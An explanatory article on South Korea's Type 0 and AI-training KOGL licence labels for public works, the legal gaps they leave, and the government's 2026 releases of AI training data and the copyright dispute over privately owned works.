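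The effect would depend on what the evaluators count. If they credit any label, an agency could do well by labelling everything Type 4, and AI developers would gain nothing. If they credit only Type 0 and the AI type, agencies would have an incentive to use the new labels, but also to relabel works in bulk without checking who owns them.

People and organisations that have difficulty using KOGL works for AI training can ask KCISA for help, including on whether they may use particular works, according to Digital Today. This responds fairly directly to companies' complaints in July 2025 that they did not know which data they could use. KCISA should be able to explain easily what a label means. It will often have more difficulty saying whether the agency that applied the label was entitled to do so, because the contracts are in that agency's files.

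The culture ministry plans a project with KCISA to process public works into data ready for AI training and release it. Companies could then avoid paying separately to clean the same documents. The data would be most useful to universities and small companies, which can least afford the preparation. KCISA recommended in 2023 that the government select public works suitable for training, and the new project would also prepare them.

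The processing would also require someone to check the works individually, or at least series by series. KCISA would have to confirm that each work had a suitable label before releasing it, and could correct mistakes along the way. The processed collection would therefore be more reliable than the collections on the agencies' own websites, though smaller.

The government promised to amend the Copyright Act to require a KOGL label on public works. Many works now have no label, and the requirement would mean users no longer have to guess whether an agency withheld a work deliberately or forgot to label it.

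However, mandatory labels would not necessarily be open ones. Seo and Joung had proposed making Type 1 compulsory, but Digital Today's account of the government's promise to make labels mandatory does not specify a type. If the amendment leaves the choice to agencies, a cautious agency could comply by using Type 4 without the AI type, which would leave commercial developers no better off. A rule that made the AI type the default, with exceptions for listed reasons, would open far more works to training.

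The amendment is also the only one of the four measures that needs a vote in parliament. The labels were quicker to introduce because the culture ministry could change its licensing system on its own.

### The ministers' reasons

Culture minister Choi Hwi-young called public works a key resource that could lead the AI industry, and promised that his ministry would keep refining the system. Bae instead cited a principle of opening as much taxpayer-funded data as possible, and said the ministries would cooperate so that data could flow and people could use it without bottlenecks.

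Bae's argument about taxpayers is the same one parliament heard in 2013, when it added Article 24-2 to the Act. It strongly supports Type 0, because if the public has already paid for a report, it is hard to see why a teacher or publisher should have to meet conditions to use it.

The argument fits the AI type less well. Under Type 4 with the AI type, a company may train a commercial model on a report, but a taxpayer needs permission to print a revised edition. Choi's argument about industry explains that difference better. Another explanation, which neither minister mentioned in these remarks, is that agencies wanting to control reprints might refuse to open their works at all if Type 0 were the only option.

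The 2025 trial had reserved the works for teams building Korean models, but the new labels are open to anyone, and the reports on the plan mention no restriction to Korean companies. A foreign developer could apparently train on the same press releases as Naver or Upstage. A Korean company would therefore benefit mainly from being able to plan around material that it had previously been afraid to use.

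## Legal questions the new labels leave

A label shows that an agency permits a use. That is enough for a press release written by a ministry's own staff and containing no photographs. But other people own parts of many government documents or appear in them, and a company may want to do more than train on them.

The detailed 2016 KOGL terms cover only Types 1 to 4, so applying them to the new labels is an inference. It is a fairly natural one for the AI type, which is always used together with one of those four types.

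### Material that belongs to someone else

Suppose a city publishes a tourism report. City staff wrote the text, a freelance photographer took the pictures, one chart comes from a bank's study, and a design studio drew the cover. The city labels the PDF Type 0.

It is settled that the city can license only the rights it holds. The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism tells agencies to obtain the rights to quoted photographs, or the rights holders' consent, before labeling a report. If a cover designer does not agree, the ministry suggests releasing the report without the cover.

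Seo and Joung explain how the law divides such documents. If people can use each contributor's part separately, the document is a combined work, and the agency may open only its own part. If they can't, it is a joint work, and all the authors must agree. The tourism report is a combined work, so the Type 0 label is valid for the city's text but not for the photographs, the chart or the cover. A developer who extracts only the text avoids most of this problem, but one who trains an image model on the report would be using the parts for which the label isn't valid.

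Small purchases are a common source of mistakes. One agency asked the ministry about texts and pictures it had bought for under a million won each, with only an oral agreement. The ministry replied that the copyright stays with the creator unless there is a separate contract, since nobody has reason to sell full rights so cheaply. The agency had bought only the right to use the material on its website.

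The ministry also warned that agencies usually keep documents for five years, so most older contracts no longer exist. Agencies can add the AI type to old works, but the ownership of those works is the hardest to check.

If the label is wrong, the photographer can take action against the company that copied the pictures. According to the ministry's summary of the remedies in the Copyright Act, an owner can claim damages only from someone who infringed intentionally or negligently, but can demand that the infringement stop without proving intent or negligence. A company that relied on an official label therefore has a reasonable argument that it owes no damages, but it may still have to stop using the pictures.

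It is unclear how much checking a court would expect. A company that copied a million reports could not have read the photo credits in all of them, as it could have with a single report, and a judge might consider that an excuse or a reason for blame.

The company would have trouble passing the loss on to the city, because the KOGL terms exclude the agency's liability. A court might not let an agency rely on that exclusion, though, if its official had never looked at the contract. The city may be better protected than the company if it signed a contract like the ministry's model for buying copyright. Under that model, the seller guarantees that the work infringes nobody's copyright, portrait rights or trademarks, and owes damages for breach.

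Seo and Joung cite a 2016 criticism, made long before the new labels, that the law exempts neither the agency nor the user from liability. Parliament could protect users who rely on an official label in good faith and have the photographer claim compensation from the agency instead. Such a rule would be more useful if the government introduces the compulsory labels it has promised, because officials would then have to label many more works.

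Until then, the parties can at least avoid a lawsuit by going to the Korea Copyright Commission, where a panel of one to three experts helps them reach a settlement. The settlement has the same force as one made in court.

### Works without a label

Article 24-2 already lets a company train on a ministry's unlabelled press release unless a listed exception applies, though the company must name the source. Knowing which works qualify is difficult, and even KCISA acknowledged that the scope of "public work" was still ambiguous in places.

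A Type 4 label on a government agency's own report conflicts with Article 24-2, which allows the commercial use and adaptation that Type 4 forbids. Which one prevails probably depends on whether the agency followed the ministry's procedure, which is to register a work with the Copyright Commission before restricting it to Types 2, 3 or 4. If the work is registered and the agency also manages it as state property, it falls outside Article 24-2 and the Type 4 conditions hold. If the agency chose Type 4 without registering the work, the Act presumably still permits training, because an official can't override a statute with a label. A company that wants to train on a particularly valuable report has reason to check the register.

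Article 24-2 does not permit the use of public institutions' works, so developers who want to train on a work without a suitable label can rely only on fair use. In comments to the Copyright Commission, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association for technology companies, argued that training is highly transformative because developers extract facts and patterns, which copyright does not protect (CCIA, 2024). It also argued that the copies cannot replace the originals because the public never sees them, and that a single work usually has little effect on a large model.

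CCIA's members would obviously benefit from this conclusion, but the argument is fairly persuasive for a research report that anyone can read for free. It is weaker for a statistical yearbook that an institution sells.

Under the government's 2026 guide, training generally requires permission unless an exception such as fair use applies, according to Asia IP's summary, *South Korea issues guidance on copyright and AI training data* (2026). In *Study on Limitations of Economic Copyright in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), the law professor JaeHoon Lee found no Korean court ruling on whether training is fair use. A bill to create a specific exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, had failed in the previous parliament.

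The AI type may strengthen or weaken the fair use argument. A company could say that an agency willing to license its works for free loses no income when someone trains on an unlabelled one. The agency could reply that it had an easy way to permit training and chose not to. The company's point seems stronger for now, since a missing label may mean only that no official has looked at the work.

### People who appear in the documents

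A copyright licence does not waive the rights of the people in a photograph. When an agency asked about members' pictures in its newsletter, the ministry answered that the pictures were in principle not open to free use unless every member consented. Even a member who consented to free use may not have expected a company to train a face generator on the picture. Whether the earlier consent covers such training would depend on its wording.

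Data protection law applies separately. The Personal Information Protection Act covers information that identifies a living person, either alone or when easily combined with other information. This includes names, resident registration numbers and images. The information does not have to be secret, so a name in a published press release is still personal data.

The Supreme Court held in 2006 that a disclosure is an unlawful invasion of privacy only if, among other things, the public did not already know the information. A company that trains on published documents therefore has a good defense against many privacy claims, but not necessarily against a claim under data protection law.

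The ministry does not treat the name and position of an official who was carrying out public duties as private information for the purposes of Article 24-2, so a document that includes them remains free to use under copyright law. A company using the document still needs a lawful basis for processing the name.

The legal basis for processing personal data was unsettled when the labels appeared. Four weeks earlier, the Korea Legislation Research Institute had published *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), which describes an urgent need for rules that protect personal data without hindering AI. A cautious developer can remove names and blur faces before training. This does little harm to a report on sewage treatment, but it spoils a collection of photographs of public events.

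### Where "AI training" ends

Type 0 works are free for every use, so what counts as training matters only for the AI type. Asia Business Daily reported that this label permits free use "exclusively for AI training purposes". Several commercially important activities are hard to classify under that phrase.

Lee divides AI product development into five stages: collecting data, preparing it, training the model, evaluating and optimising it, and generating output. The permission has to cover the copying in the first two stages, because otherwise nobody could use the permission.

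The permission should also cover fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller collection, such as a set of legal questions and answers. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights in the same way as the original training.

It is less certain whether the permission to train also covers evaluation. A developer might turn a government-owned report into test questions and never train on them. Engineers could reasonably call testing part of training, but the model learns nothing from the test.

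Retrieval is the most important doubtful case. When a user asks a question, many chatbots search a stored collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it is hard to call it training, and the conditions of the accompanying label probably apply.

With Type 1 that is a minor problem. The program can identify the report it fetched and show the source beside the answer, which isn't reliably possible for something the model learned in training. With Type 4, a company could train a commercial chatbot on a yearbook but apparently could not let the chatbot look anything up in it. This is odd, because looking up a figure is usually much more accurate than relying on what the model learned.

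Another reason to doubt that users may share a prepared dataset is that the ministry does not allow them to pass on a labelled work under the same label. Other people have to get the work from the source and use it under the agency's own permission.

Suppose a university cleans 50,000 reports labeled both Type 4 and the AI type, and wants to publish the result. The files are altered copies, which Type 4 forbids, and uploading them is not itself training. The university could argue that the dataset is only for training. It would be safer to publish a list of web addresses with the cleaning program, so that everyone can build the same dataset from the agencies' own sites, though this would stop working if an agency redesigned its website and the addresses changed.

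The last stage is output, where a model sometimes reproduces passages from its training data almost word for word. Permission to train on a yearbook does not cover publishing pages from it. According to Asia IP's account of the government's guide, output that is substantially similar to a human-made work could lead to an infringement claim.

According to Lee, the owner would have to prove under existing Korean case law that the material is a protected work, that the claimant owns it, and that the defendant had access to it and produced something substantially similar without permission. Courts compare only original expression. The Supreme Court refused to protect common musical elements in two cases, one over the song "Love is Not for Everyone" and the other over a song from the television drama *Dream High*. By the same reasoning, a chatbot may give the yearbook's unemployment rate but should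 not reproduce the two pages of commentary that follow it.

If the rule that any breach ends the licence also applies to the AI type, a company whose chatbot reproduced a page of a Type 4 yearbook might lose its permission to keep the yearbook in its training archive. That would be a harsh penalty for an accident, and the ministry may not have intended it. Still, the possibility gives companies a good reason to block answers that match long passages of the training data.

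### Moral rights and withdrawn labels

Most works by officials raise no moral rights problem. When staff write a document as part of their job and the agency publishes it in its own name, Article 9 of the Copyright Act normally makes the agency the author, so only the agency that permitted the use could object to it. Contractors and freelancers keep their moral rights, so the photographer in the tourism example could still object after selling every economic right to the city.

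The photographer has a right to be named, but Article 12 lets a user leave the name out where the nature of the work or the purpose and form of the use make that unavoidable. A developer has a good argument that this exception applies, at least to the model's answers. The right to integrity has a similar exception for unavoidable changes, but it doesn't cover changes to the essential content.

Korean courts have enforced that right. In 1994 the Seoul High Court ruled against a broadcaster that had recorded a 63-minute lecture for a one-hour programme and cut 23 minutes of important material without the speaker's agreement.

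Cleaning and tokenising a report probably don't harm its author, since nobody reads the altered version. The model's output is riskier. The ministry gives the example of a user who misleads readers by changing the findings or figures in a research report. A chatbot that attributes the wrong figures to a named researcher is a similar case, but a court would first have to decide whether the company had changed the report or only made a false statement about it.

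The ministry's sample consent form for KOGL labels also leaves a gap for the AI type. Outside authors who sign it for Type 1 or 2, which allow changes, promise not to use their integrity right, even against changes to essential parts of the work. They can still object in special circumstances, such as serious damage to the research results or to their reputation. Authors who signed for Type 3 or 4 made no such promise, but the AI type now lifts the ban on changes under those types for training. An agency that wants to add the AI type to a contractor's report should therefore ask for this promise too.

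Under the 2019 guidelines, an agency may also stop supplying a work if its label needs changing, if a dispute arises, or if the use seriously infringes someone else's rights. The ministry gives the example of a Type 1 work that users altered so misleadingly that the agency had to move it to Type 3. The agency must announce the withdrawal on its website immediately.

Users who relied on the earlier label may keep using the work, but the 2016 terms make an exception where the use infringes a third party's rights. A company that has already trained a model is therefore fairly safe if the agency withdraws the label only out of caution, but not if it does so because a contractor never agreed to the label.

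In that case the company would have to delete the report from its archive, but it is unclear whether it would also have to withdraw the model. If the weights do not contain a recognisable copy of the report, the company can argue that running the model no longer uses it, though that argument is much weaker if the model can reproduce the report's text.

### Foreign companies and foreign law

The KOGL terms for Types 1 to 4 contain no nationality condition, and the Cultural Heritage Administration's English version gives permission to "the user". Article 24-2 doesn't mention nationality either. A foreign company's main worry would be the ministry's guidelines, which describe the aim as free use by the *gungmin*, a word that usually means the Korean people. But that phrase states a purpose, and the guidelines' definition of free use has no nationality limit.

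The ministry's commentary also allows a public institution to leave a work unlabelled if it fears harm from the work's "outflow abroad". This exception would make little sense if the labels already excluded foreigners. Under the separate system for public data, the Open Government Data Portal likewise offers reuse to "anyone". Foreign companies therefore probably have the same permission under the new labels, unless the labels' terms provide otherwise.

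Where the company copies the works may matter more than where it comes from. Article 24-2 limits copyright under Korean law, so it does not authorise copying in a data centre in Ireland or Virginia. To copy there, the company needs a licence that applies abroad or an exception in local law. The European Union and Japan have exceptions for text and data mining, as Asia IP notes, while the United States relies on fair use. A label is therefore more useful to a foreign developer than the statute, if its terms apply outside Korea.

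The United States avoids labels for works that federal employees prepare as part of their duties. These works have no copyright there, so an agency has no copyright permission to give or withdraw. This approach is simpler than Type 0, and some of the scholars cited by Seo and Joung wanted Korea to follow it. Commissioned material remains a problem, however, because a contractor's report can still have copyright.

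The United Kingdom's Open Government Licence is closer to KOGL Type 1. It allows commercial use and adaptation but requires users to acknowledge the source. When listing every credit would be impractical, version 3 lets them link to a page of credits instead, which would suit a training dataset quite well. The licence also expressly excludes personal data and any third-party rights that the public body can't license, so a British developer has to be just as careful as a Korean one with a freelance photographer's pictures.

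## What has been opened since February 2026

Ten months after the Type 0 and AI type labels took effect, it is still unclear how many works carry them. The news reports on the labels and on the government's 2026 data releases contain no count, don't name the agencies that have applied the labels, and give no figures for how many people have asked KCISA's advice desk for help. The culture ministry may well have the numbers, since the government counted 33.4 million labelled items in 2025.

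Ministries released or promised a great deal of other data for AI training during the year. The largest release, in August, contained about 35 million items, slightly more than all the labelled works of 2025. These releases do not appear to result from the January decision, since no report on them mentions Type 0 or the AI type, and some of the data has much narrower terms.

### What a count would have to include

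A single total would not be very informative, because Type 0 also covers works whose copyright has expired. If a museum relabels 100,000 old photographs, the total rises but developers gain no new rights. The number of works with the AI type beside Type 2 or Type 4 would be much more useful, because for those works the new label lifts a ban on commercial use.

An item may be a photograph, a two-page press release or a 400-page report, so the amount of text matters more than the number of files for training a language model.

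Anyone could roughly estimate the share of Type 4 works on the KOGL site that have the AI type by checking 1,000 of them at random. This would take a few days and would not require the ministry's help. If none had the AI type, the true share would very probably be below 0.3 percent. The estimate would not cover the many works that agencies publish only on their own websites.

Figures from the advice desk would be harder to interpret. A small number of questions could mean that the labels are clear, or that few developers have heard of the desk.

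### The compulsory label

In November 2025 the government planned to make KOGL labels compulsory in 2026, Asia Business Daily reported. In January 2026 it confirmed that it would do so by amending the Copyright Act, according to Digital Today.

The National Assembly amended the Act at least twice in early 2026, apparently for other purposes. Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Copyright Act including copyright protection regulation* describes an amendment of 10 February against piracy. Running a site that links to illegal copies for profit now counts as infringement, and telecommunications companies fall under the rules for online service providers. The second amendment, of 31 March, requires organisations that manage copyrights for their members to act diligently in those members' interests, and the larger ones to hold electronic general meetings, according to Asia Business Daily's *Reauthorization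 System Introduced and Electronic General Meetings Mandated for Copyright Trust Organizations*. Neither account mentions a duty to label public works.

The labelling duty was also missing from the main programme of a seminar on reforming the Act, which the Korea Copyright Commission planned for 20 November. ZDNet Korea's *한국저작권위원회, AI시대 저작권법 개정 논의* (2026) lists the two main topics as a new right for performers against AI imitations and a revision of the rules on transmitting works to the public. This is weak evidence, because scholars choose seminar topics for many reasons and a labelling duty is not a very exciting topic.

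There is no sign that the government has introduced the amendment or that parliament has passed it. A bill could be in committee without press coverage, and the Assembly's public bill database would show whether one is. The government will miss its own date unless a bill passes in the last weeks of December. Until one passes, the duty to label still rests on the ministry's guidelines.

### Data releases and their terms

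The table lists the main releases and plans of 2026. The culture datasets belong to the same programme as the interior ministry's 25 and are probably among them, so adding the two rows together could count them twice.

| Data | Date | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Library text data | Plan of 4 February | No figure given | Copyright expired or cleared; no KOGL label mentioned |
| Interior ministry's "high-value" datasets | Plan of 1 June | 25 datasets due in 2026 | Public data; no KOGL label mentioned |
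| Broadcast images and footage | Opened 5 August | About 1.17 million items | Education and research only, in a secure zone |
| Foundation model teams' datasets | Opened 27 August | 29 datasets, about 35.44 million items | AI Hub's terms and each dataset's own conditions |
| Culture datasets | Due in December | 5 datasets | Terms not announced; no KOGL label mentioned |

### The National Library's plan

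A week after the ministers presented the labels, the National Library of Korea announced that it would turn some of its out-of-copyright and rights-cleared works into text data, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Library of Korea Releases Text Data for "Homegrown AI" Training*. The library wanted to support the sovereign foundation model project with the science ministry, and to open the data to everyone through the "Shared Library" section of its website. Despite the word "Releases" in the headline, this was a plan for the year, with no number of books or release date.

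The AI type label makes little difference for works whose copyright has expired, since nobody needs permission to train on them. For works with cleared rights, whether the library can apply the label depends on what the author or publisher agreed to. Someone who let the library display a novel online did not necessarily agree to AI training, and the library can't put the label on a book just because it owns a copy.

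Copyright limits how far the plan can grow. The library also intended to collect more than 330,000 printed volumes and about 400,000 digital items in 2026, but others presumably still hold the copyright to most of them. The books that are certainly free of copyright tend to be many decades old, with spellings and vocabulary that few Koreans now use. They would help a model more with reading historical documents than with answering questions about this year's housing subsidies.

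### The interior ministry's datasets

On 1 June the interior ministry completed its plans to release 25 datasets that it considered especially valuable to companies. Lee Tae-hyung (2026), in *South Korea to release 25 high-value AI public datasets this year*, reported that the ministry had released ten such datasets in 2025 and intended to reach about 100 by 2028. The ministry had surveyed more than 800 companies and listed roughly 3,280 candidates, from which outside experts chose the 25.

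The 2026 group includes photographs of crop diseases with descriptions, inspection records of suspension bridges, and Fair Trade Commission rulings in a form suitable for AI training. The datasets are public data, which a separate statute covers. Some contents, such as the photographs, may also be public works, but Lee Tae-hyung does not mention KOGL labels.

Records of counselling calls with families and young people contain personal information, a problem that copyright labels cannot solve. The ministry will therefore release synthetic data instead, meaning invented records with the same structure and statistical patterns as the real ones. Developers can then train on those patterns without receiving records of real calls. How well this works depends on the quality of the imitation, and rare cases are usually the hardest to imitate.

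### Broadcast material for research

On 5 August the broadcasting regulator and the Korea Radio Promotion Association opened about 1.17 million items from television. *방송영상 AI 학습 데이터 117만 건, 국민에 개방* (Park, 2026) reports ten kinds of material, including backgrounds, people, objects, typefaces and subtitles. Developers had long wanted broadcast footage, but copyright, portrait rights and the separate rights of performers and broadcasters had made it difficult to use.

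The regulator addressed this by controlling access to the data. Use is free, but only for education and research, and people must apply and be approved to work with the data in AI Hub's secure zone, a controlled computing environment.

These terms are much narrower than those of the AI type, which allows commercial training. Many people have rights in a television programme, so the restriction is understandable, and the regulator probably could not have used a KOGL label for most of the material.

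Under these terms, a company could not sell a model from a successful research project. It would first have to get the broadcasters' permission or train the model again without their footage.

### The foundation model teams' datasets

The largest release came on 27 August, when the science ministry published 29 datasets on AI Hub. The five teams in the sovereign foundation model project had built them with 15 billion won of public money from the 2025 budget. Kim (2026), in *'독파모' 학습데이터 29종 푼다…1.56조 토큰 'AI허브' 개방*, put the total at about 35.44 million items, or an estimated 1.56 trillion tokens, and described what each team contributed:

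- **NAVER Cloud** supplied 2.34 million publicly available videos, 520,000 broadcast videos, 15.5 million texts based on video clips, and 12 million spoken questions and answers.
- **Upstage** supplied a trillion tokens for pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a large mass of text, and 500,000 items for later training.
- **SK Telecom** supplied difficult reasoning problems in mathematics, science and law, speech and image data, and about 10,000 prompts for testing whether a model behaves safely by the standards of Korean law and society.
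- **NC AI** supplied seven datasets based on material such as technical documents from manufacturing and recordings of people making enquiries and complaints to public offices.
- **LG AI Research** filmed more than 50 kinds of housework in 50 Korean homes and labelled over 170,000 clips, mainly for training robots and models that interpret video.

The totals mostly reflect two teams' datasets. NAVER Cloud's material makes up about 86 percent of the items, and Upstage's pre-training text makes up about 64 percent of the tokens. Developers therefore depend largely on Upstage for written Korean and on NAVER Cloud for video.

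The science ministry estimated that the data could in theory train a model with 70 to 80 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. That matches a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 78 billion parameters for 1.56 trillion tokens. Many developers now use far more text per parameter, so a company would probably combine these datasets with others.

Before the release, the NIA and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, checked the data for quality, personal information and harmful content, and removed data with licence restrictions. The project's rules required the teams to open at least half of what they had built with the public money. Four teams released everything that passed the checks, while LG AI Research released a statistical selection that met the minimum.

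The removal of restricted data may have affected government works in particular. The 2025 exemption covered only the five teams, so if one of them had put exempted works into a dataset, the NIA could not simply have extended the exemption to everyone else. If those works had carried the AI type, outsiders could at least have trained on them. Neither Kim nor Shin & Kim mentions whether the teams' datasets contained any of the exempted works, before or after the checks.

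The 29 datasets are government-funded training data, but not necessarily public works. Shin & Kim advised users to check AI Hub's terms and each dataset's conditions to see whether commercial use, redistribution and secondary uses are allowed. Some of the data is available only in the secure zone.

Sources differ on who may download the data. Kim describes it as free for Korean companies, researchers, students and other citizens, while Financial News says it is available to "anyone in South Korea". Both descriptions leave out developers abroad, but the reports on Type 0 and the AI type mention no such limit.

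The ministry plans to release more data after the project's second evaluation.

### The culture datasets due in December

The culture ministry runs the KOGL system, so its own data releases are the most natural place to look for the new labels. On 3 September it announced five datasets from four bodies. Lee Do-won (2026), in *문체부, 국악·관광 등 AI 데이터 5종 개방*, described the contents:

- The National Gugak Center is preparing recordings and images of traditional music, with notes on genre, instruments, rhythms and playing techniques.
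- The National Library's Sejong branch is turning policy documents that it is able to open into questions and answers.
- The Korea Tourism Organization is updating its travel information in several languages and adding more regional videos.
- KCISA is preparing 3D models of cultural objects, traditional clothing and patterns, with descriptions that experts have checked.

The added notes could be more useful to a developer than the files themselves. A model trained on a thousand unlabelled recordings may learn what Korean traditional music sounds like, but it won't learn the names of the rhythms. With the policy questions and answers, the library would have made the new text itself, so developers could skip the step that conflicts most clearly with Types 3 and 4.

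The ministry will also provide connections that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside data and tools. A chatbot could then look up a festival's dates when a user asks. The AI type probably doesn't cover this kind of retrieval, so the datasets will need terms that do.

Neither Lee Do-won nor Financial News' *Unleashing AI on Everything from Traditional Music to Tourism* (2026) mentions Type 0 or the AI type. The data will go on the government's public data portal, which has its own conditions. According to the Open Government Data Portal, some data has "no limit on the scope of use", while other data comes with terms modelled on Creative Commons licences. These may require credit, forbid commercial use or changes, or require users to share adapted versions under the same licence. If the ministry chose terms that forbid changes, developers would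 face the same uncertainty they had with Type 3. Data with no limit on its use would be about as useful to them as a Type 0 work.

The ministry did not specify a day in December, and as of 5 December there was no confirmation that the datasets were on the portal. The ministry plans to open seven more in 2027.

The portal already has a dataset closer to the government writing developers wanted in 2025. The Ministry of Public Administration and Security's *Government Official Documents AI Learning Data Search Service* (2023) offers press releases, speeches, policy reports and plans for meetings and events. The ministry, now called the Ministry of the Interior and Safety in English, kept the tables and pictures and added exercises in summarising, rewriting and answering questions. The portal showed 242 uses by December 2025, two years after the ministry registered the service. The portal listed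 access as allowed for development but not for a running service.

The ministry registered this dataset more than two years before Type 0 and the AI type existed, so it is not a success of the new labels, though a developer who found it in a list of government data for AI could easily mistake it for one.

### The October amendment to the AI Basic Act

Each government programme has so far decided how much of its training data to share. On 13 October the Cabinet approved an amendment to the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, that makes sharing a legal duty. Kim's *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대* (2026) reported that training data built in government projects will have to go to AI Hub, directly or through a link from another system. AI Hub has existed since 2018 and held 945 datasets from government projects at the end of 2025, along with others from companies and research institutes.

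The duty has broad exceptions. A project's operator may withhold data on grounds of trade secrets, personal information, copyright infringement or national security, among other reasons that a presidential decree will set out. The operator decides whether an exception applies, and Kim mentions no outside review. A company that wants to keep an expensive dataset to itself could find a copyright problem in almost any large collection of text, so a lot depends on how strictly the decree defines the exceptions.

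The new labels could matter to the amendment. Suppose a company uses public money to turn 10,000 reports by public institutions into questions and answers. If the reports carry only Type 4, the company has a good reason to withhold the result. If they also carry the AI type, others may train on the reports, but it is unclear whether the company may share its altered version. If they carry Type 0, the company could not cite the licence as a reason to withhold the result, provided that the institutions owned the rights. As agencies put more works under Type 0, the copyright exception should keep fewer datasets off AI Hub.

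The amendment concerns data from government projects, including data that private companies build. It does not itself label anything, and a ministry's ordinary press releases keep whatever label they already have. The amendment also allows ministers to give suppliers money and technical help, and requires measures to maintain the quality of the data.

The same day, the Cabinet approved a companion amendment to the data industry law. It strengthens "One-Window", a search service that shows users which platform holds the data they need. In August the service covered 73 public platforms and 15 private ones. Once the amendment takes effect, the science minister will be able to ask public institutions and companies where their data is, and public institutions will have to answer unless they have a special reason not to. This should partly address companies' complaint in July 2025 that they could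 not find public data, but finding data doesn't give them permission to train AI on it.

Kim gives no date for a National Assembly vote, but the timetable strongly suggests that parliament had already passed both amendments. The Korean Cabinet considers laws at two points: before the government submits its own bill, and after parliament passes a law but before the president promulgates it. The science ministry expects these amendments to take effect in April 2027, six months after promulgation, so the president would have to promulgate them in October 2026. That would be impossible if parliament had yet to vote.

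An earlier amendment to the same Act, which combined nine bills in December 2025, created a legal basis for supplying public data as training data, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*. The October amendment adds a duty to supply data from government projects.

### Evidence of better models or lower costs

The figures on these releases measure how much material was made available. None of the reports compares a model trained on the opened material with one trained without it, or includes a company's account of what it saved.

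The clearest example of use is LBOX, a Korean company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Lee Tae-hyung reported that the company trains its legal AI on official interpretations of statutes and rulings in administrative appeals, both published by the Ministry of Government Legislation. The Copyright Act already excludes rulings in administrative appeals from protection, so this example isn't evidence that the new labels help. Lee's report also doesn't measure how much LBOX's answers improved.

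Any of the five teams could test for an improvement fairly easily. The team would train two small models on the same amount of text, one with government works in the mixture and one with other Korean text in their place. It would then ask both models questions about Korean laws, public services and places, and check whether the first made fewer mistakes. The questions would need to be new, since a model that had seen the answers in a press release might just repeat them.

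Shin & Kim expect the August datasets to save start-ups and smaller companies considerable time and money. That is plausible, because few of them could afford to film 50 homes or label 170,000 video clips. The government spent 15 billion won, or roughly 420 won per released item, but this is only a loose guide to the savings. The money also paid for data that LG AI Research kept back, and a company saves nothing by downloading a dataset it would never have built.

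Because the documents were already free to read, any savings from Type 0 and the AI type would mostly come from spending less on legal advice, sorting works by label and negotiating with agencies. Those savings could be large for a small developer, but they would be spread across its legal and engineering budgets, and it would have little reason to publish them.

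## Privately owned works: dispute and rules, December 2025 to November 2026

Type 0 and the AI type do not cover privately owned novels, newspaper articles, songs or films. To train on these, a developer still needs the owner's permission or has to rely on fair use. In December 2025, six weeks before the labels appeared, a presidential committee proposed to change that.

### "Use first, pay later"

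The National AI Strategy Committee, which the government launched in September 2025 to coordinate its AI policy, published a draft Korea AI Action Plan on 15 December. In item 32 of 98, the committee wanted "explicit exceptions under the Copyright Act" so that developers could collect and analyse data from the web "without legal uncertainty". Stephens (2026), a critic of the plan, quotes this English wording in *Korea's AI Action Plan*.

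Normally a company asks the owner, agrees on a price and then copies the work. Baek Eun-ok, a computer scientist at Hanyang University who heads the committee's data subcommittee, said the idea was to move to "use first, settle later", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't committee faces backlash after 'use first, settle later' AI data training*. Korean copyright law already allowed this for a few special purposes, such as educational materials. The committee was considering it for two kinds of material:

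- data on the public web whose owners are hard to identify
- works whose owners are known but have not opted out, meaning that they have not marked the work as closed to AI training

Including works with known owners greatly widened the proposal. As described, it would have let a company train on an article with the publisher's name at the top, unless the publisher had attached the right notice. Stephens also complained that the draft contained little on how to calculate or pay out the money.

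Baek argued for the proposal by saying that developers facing legal uncertainty were choosing not to use data at all. If so, the owners were earning nothing from it. A committee official told Korea JoongAng Daily that leaving the terms to market negotiation could take several more years, while foreign models had already been trained on virtually everything on the public internet.

Industry groups gave their views at a roundtable in Seoul on 15 January 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds*. Park Yeonjeong of the Korea Artificial Intelligence and Software Industry Association said that small and medium-sized companies could not realistically get permission for every work. Choi Jiyoung of the Korea Startup Forum worried about falling behind Japan. Cho Younggi of the Korea Internet Corporations Association doubted that anyone would agree to a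 government formula for compensation, and thought that small start-ups would struggle with the procedures. He was objecting to the "pay later" half of the proposal, so the industry side was not united behind it, although it stood to gain.

The argument about the cost of getting permission is convincing for a web forum with a million posts by people who use nicknames, because no company could find all of them and most would be owed very little. It is much less convincing for a newspaper publisher or a music rights society, where one contract can cover a whole catalogue. As the argument about foreign models holds, Korean companies may be at a disadvantage, but a Korean exception would not necessarily remove it. Choi Sung-jai, a law professor at Sejong University, warned that overseas companies could profit from training on Korean content.

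### What creators and publishers objected to

On 13 January, sixteen organisations issued a joint statement demanding that the government withdraw the plan. They included the Korea Broadcasting Association, the Korea Music Copyright Association and the Korea Scenario Writers Guild, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Is It Okay to Steal Creative Works for AI?*. They objected mainly that the government was sacrificing private property for the commercial interests of AI companies. In a separate opinion, the Korea Newspaper Association called unpaid or cheap use of news "free-riding" on publishers' investment.

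The groups also argued that once unpaid or low-cost use became normal, it might be impossible to restore meaningful compensation (Park Ga-young, 2026, *South Korean creator, copyright groups oppose 'use first, pay later' stance*). One reason, a representative of the Korea Music Copyright Association told Korea JoongAng Daily, is that creators would have less bargaining power if they received compensation instead of usage fees. An owner who can refuse can hold out for a better price. After training, a refusal achieves very little because the company can't easily remove one song from a finished model. The owner can then only argue about the amount, probably under a formula written by somebody else.

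They feared that an opt-out based on machine-readable technical measures would leave most individual creators unable to defend their rights, Park Ga-young reports. The usual measure is robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages of a website to avoid. A newspaper can edit its own file in minutes, but a songwriter whose lyrics appear on fifty other people's websites can't edit the files on those sites. Any notice she adds today also has no effect on copies that companies collected last year.

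The law lets people use works for education first and pay later because education serves the public. Choi Sung-jai saw no social consensus that AI development has comparable value. An AI product that helps patients understand their prescriptions might have such value, but it is harder to say the same of one that generates imitation illustrations for sale, and a company may build both on the same model.

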